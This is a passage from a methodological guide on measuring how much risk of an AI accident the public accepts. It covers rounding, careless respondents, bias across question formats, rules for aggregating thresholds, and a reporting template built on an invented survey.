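Treating answers as intervals also shows how imprecisely typed percentages measure acceptance of small risks. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 300 type 0, 250 type 1, 200 type 5, 100 type 10 and 150 type 50. At face value, 70% accept a risk of at least 1 in 1,000. But a 0 may mean anything up to 0.5%, a 1 may mean "very small", and a 50 may mean "no idea". Only the 300 people who typed 5 or 10 clearly accept 1 in 1,000, and any of the others might, so the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

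Rounding can also affect comparisons between groups. Giustinelli and colleagues found that people with more education rounded less, so graduates and non-graduates could give different numbers even if their thresholds were the same. Kleinjans and van Soest (2014) reached some different conclusions about which social and economic factors shape people's expectations when they allowed for rounding and for stock answers such as 50%.

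A surveyor can also ask for a range directly. *Capturing richer information* notes that a range distinguishes people who are unsure from people who are neutral, while a single answer in the middle of a scale does not. After the ladder, respondents could give the highest risk they would definitely accept and the lowest they would definitely refuse.

### Separating out people who ignore the probability

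A mixture model treats the sample as a blend of groups that answer in different ways. The simplest version has one group that responds to the probability and another that gives the same mix of answers whatever the probability is. If a share $m$ of the sample ignores the probability, and a share $c$ of those people say yes, the acceptance rate for a risk $p$ is

$$A(p) = (1-m)S(p) + mc$$

where $S(p)$ is the acceptance rate among people who do respond to it.

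The surveyor can work out the unknown shares by putting the two extreme offers from the follow-up questions to everyone. People who respond to the probability should say yes when the accident can't happen and no when it is certain. Suppose 88% say yes when it can't happen and 8% say yes when it is certain. The 80-point difference is the share who respond to the probability. The other 20% ignore it. They account for all of the 8% who accept a certain accident, so two in five of them say yes. If 48% of the whole sample accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, the rate among people who respond to the probability is (48 − 8)/80 = 50%. If 20% accept 1 in 100, it is (20 − 8)/80 = 15%.

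The model counts people who refuse any risk on principle as responding to the risk, because they accept the system when the accident can't happen. But some people refuse both offers because they dislike AI for other reasons. The model groups them with inattentive respondents, so the analyst still has to read their reasons.

*The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) uses a question with a known answer to estimate careless responding separately. As with the two-option training questions, doubling the number of wrong answers gives an estimate of how many people answered at random, though some of the people counted this way may have tried to understand the instructions and failed. According to *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (2024), most estimates put careless respondents at 10% to 15% of participants.

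Any such split depends on what the analyst assumes about careless answers. Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, explains that it is difficult to estimate both the number of careless respondents and the pattern of their answers from the same data, and that assuming the wrong pattern can bias the estimated number. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people land in the ladder's lowest interval and 10 in its emptiest one. If careless answers are spread evenly across the nine intervals, there can be at most 90 of them, and at least 190 of the 200 people in the lowest interval answered carefully. If careless people instead press "no" to finish sooner, all 200 could be careless, and the counts alone can't rule out either pattern.

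Kim's method doesn't require specifying the pattern in advance, but it still needs assumptions about how common careless answers are and how widely they spread. A simpler approach is to set an upper limit on the share of careless respondents and calculate the highest and lowest possible acceptance among the rest. If 30% of the sample accept a 1 in 1,000 risk and up to 15% are careless, the share of careful respondents who accept it is between 18%, if all the careless people said yes, and 35%, if they all said no.

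In the worked example, the correction to 5% fits Achen's view that steady opinions lie behind noisy answers. On Converse's view, perhaps only 36% of people have a threshold and the rest answer at random with the same spread. The correction would then be wrong, because 16% of the people who have a threshold really do accept a 1% risk.

In *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*, Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi (2001) added a third group, people who change their minds rationally, and estimated the size of each group. Their results fit Converse's account better than Achen's, but *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* still treats the source of instability as an open question. An analyst who can't tell which account fits should publish both the 5% and the 16%.

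### Why a larger sample doesn't remove bias

Random errors push some answers up and others down, so they largely cancel in a big sample. With 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 2 powers of ten, the margin of error around a median of 1 in 10,000 runs from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 7,000. With 100,000 people, it shrinks to between 1 in 10,400 and 1 in 9,600.

Surveying more people doesn't remove a bias they all share. If the wording lowers every answer by a factor of about three, the median will be too low by the same factor. A huge survey in one format can therefore be less informative than a modest survey in several formats, because its narrow margin of error leaves out the effect of the format, which is the largest source of uncertainty.

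Reporting the range of results across formats is better than averaging them, because averaging helps only if the formats' biases point in opposite directions, and a surveyor rarely has grounds to assume that. If the median is 1 in 8,000 with "possible futures" and 1 in 30,000 with "1 in x", the result is "between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 8,000, depending on the wording". This range still does not account for any bias that the formats share.

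The range also depends on how many formats the surveyor tries and how many people see each one. With four groups of 100, the highest median would typically be about three times the lowest even if the format made no difference. The surveyor should therefore choose the formats before collecting any data, use large groups, and report a margin of error for each median. The surveyor can exclude a format from the range if it has a known defect, such as a percentage box that people fill with whole numbers, as long as the surveyor explains why.

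### Which figure represents the public

Even perfect data wouldn't determine a single public tolerance, because people disagree and someone has to decide how to combine their thresholds. The corrected thresholds from the worked example give different answers under different rules:

| Rule | Highest risk it allows | Reason for choosing it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Each person counts equally and the majority decides | Up to half the public must bear a risk they reject |
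| Two-thirds accept | 1 in 33,000 | An irreversible decision needs broad support | A minority can block benefits that most people want |
| 90% accept | 1 in 350,000 | Nearly everyone exposed to the risk should agree | A small minority can block them |
| Most cautious group's median | Depends on the groups | No group should have to bear a risk that most of its members reject | The result depends on how the analyst draws the groups |

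A well-known argument for using the median comes from voting theory. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, if each person has a preferred limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it, the median limit would beat any alternative in a majority vote. But a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel, and people who are outvoted on the limit might die as a result.

Supermajority rules, like those many countries use for changing their constitutions, put the burden of proof on whoever wants to impose the risk. They treat refusal as the safe default, although people will die of cancer while cures are delayed. Noise also distorts a supermajority threshold more than the median. The raw answers give about 1 in 3.7 million as the risk that 90% accept, roughly a tenth of the corrected figure.

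The most cautious group's limit comes closest to requiring consent. Requiring consent from every individual would give each person a veto, and one person who refuses all risk would set the limit at zero. Using groups avoids that, but the lowest of many noisy medians is usually too low. If ten groups of 100 people all had a true median of 1 in 10,000, the most cautious would appear to have a median of about 1 in 24,000. The surveyor should name the groups in advance and correct for this bias, or retest the lowest group with new respondents.

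Adding up everyone's gains and losses, as a utilitarian might prefer, doesn't justify averaging the percentages either. Suppose everyone values the benefits equally, but half the public would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 and the other half only 1 in 100,000. By the formula from the first section, the first half thinks the accident is 999 times as bad as the benefits are good, and the second half thinks it is 99,999 times as bad. These ratios average 50,499, which implies a limit of 1 in 50,500. Averaging the two thresholds instead gives about 1 in 2,000, which is about 25 times as high.

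These rules come from theories of fair decision-making, and survey results can't determine which one to use. The analyst should publish the share of respondents who accept each level of risk, so that a regulator can apply any of the rules and defend that choice in public.

### A template for reporting

The figures below come from an invented survey about the AI accident, in which 1,000 people answered each wording of the question. A fifth of each group refused every offer, even after the follow-up questions, and they count as "no" throughout the table. The correction uses a reliability of 0.36 and applies only to the people who have a threshold.

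| Chance of the accident | Accept, "possible futures" | Accept, "1 in x" | Both wordings, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 8% | 1–4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 18% | 8–16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 32% | 27–40% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 55% | 48% | 53–64% |
| 1 in 1 million | 67% | 62% | 72–76% |
| 1 in 10 million | 75% | 72% | 79–80% |
| 1 in 100 million | 78% | 77% | 80% |

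Beside this table, readers need to know how the surveyor obtained the figures:

| Item | Entry for the invented survey |
|---|---|
| Question | Full wording, including 800 million deaths, 20 years, cures for most cancers and what happens after a "no" |
| Sample | 2,000 adults at randomly chosen addresses, with the response rate and the funder |
| Ordering test | 90% passed |
| Scope test | Median threshold rose by 0.9 powers of ten for 8 million deaths (2 predicted) |
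| Starting offer | Pull of 0.2 |
| Retest | 500 people after four weeks; reliability 0.36 |
| Refusals | 20% refused every offer; main reasons listed |
| Exclusions | 40 other people, still confused after the follow-up |
| Median | Between 1 in 76,000 and 1 in 24,000, after correction |
| Accepted by two-thirds | Between 1 in 460,000 and 1 in 145,000, after correction |
| Accepted by 90% | No risk, because 20% refused every offer |

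In this survey, the correction changes the overall median. Refusals put the overall median below the median for people who have a threshold, in a part of the curve that noise distorts. Without the correction, the overall median would be between 1 in 137,000 and 1 in 43,000.

The surveyor should also publish two more versions of the first table, one with only the people who passed every test and one that includes the people who were excluded. Where the excluded people's answers are missing, the surveyor can calculate the most those answers could have changed the results. If all 40 had said yes to an offer, or all had said no, the raw share of the whole sample accepting it would have changed by no more than about two percentage points.
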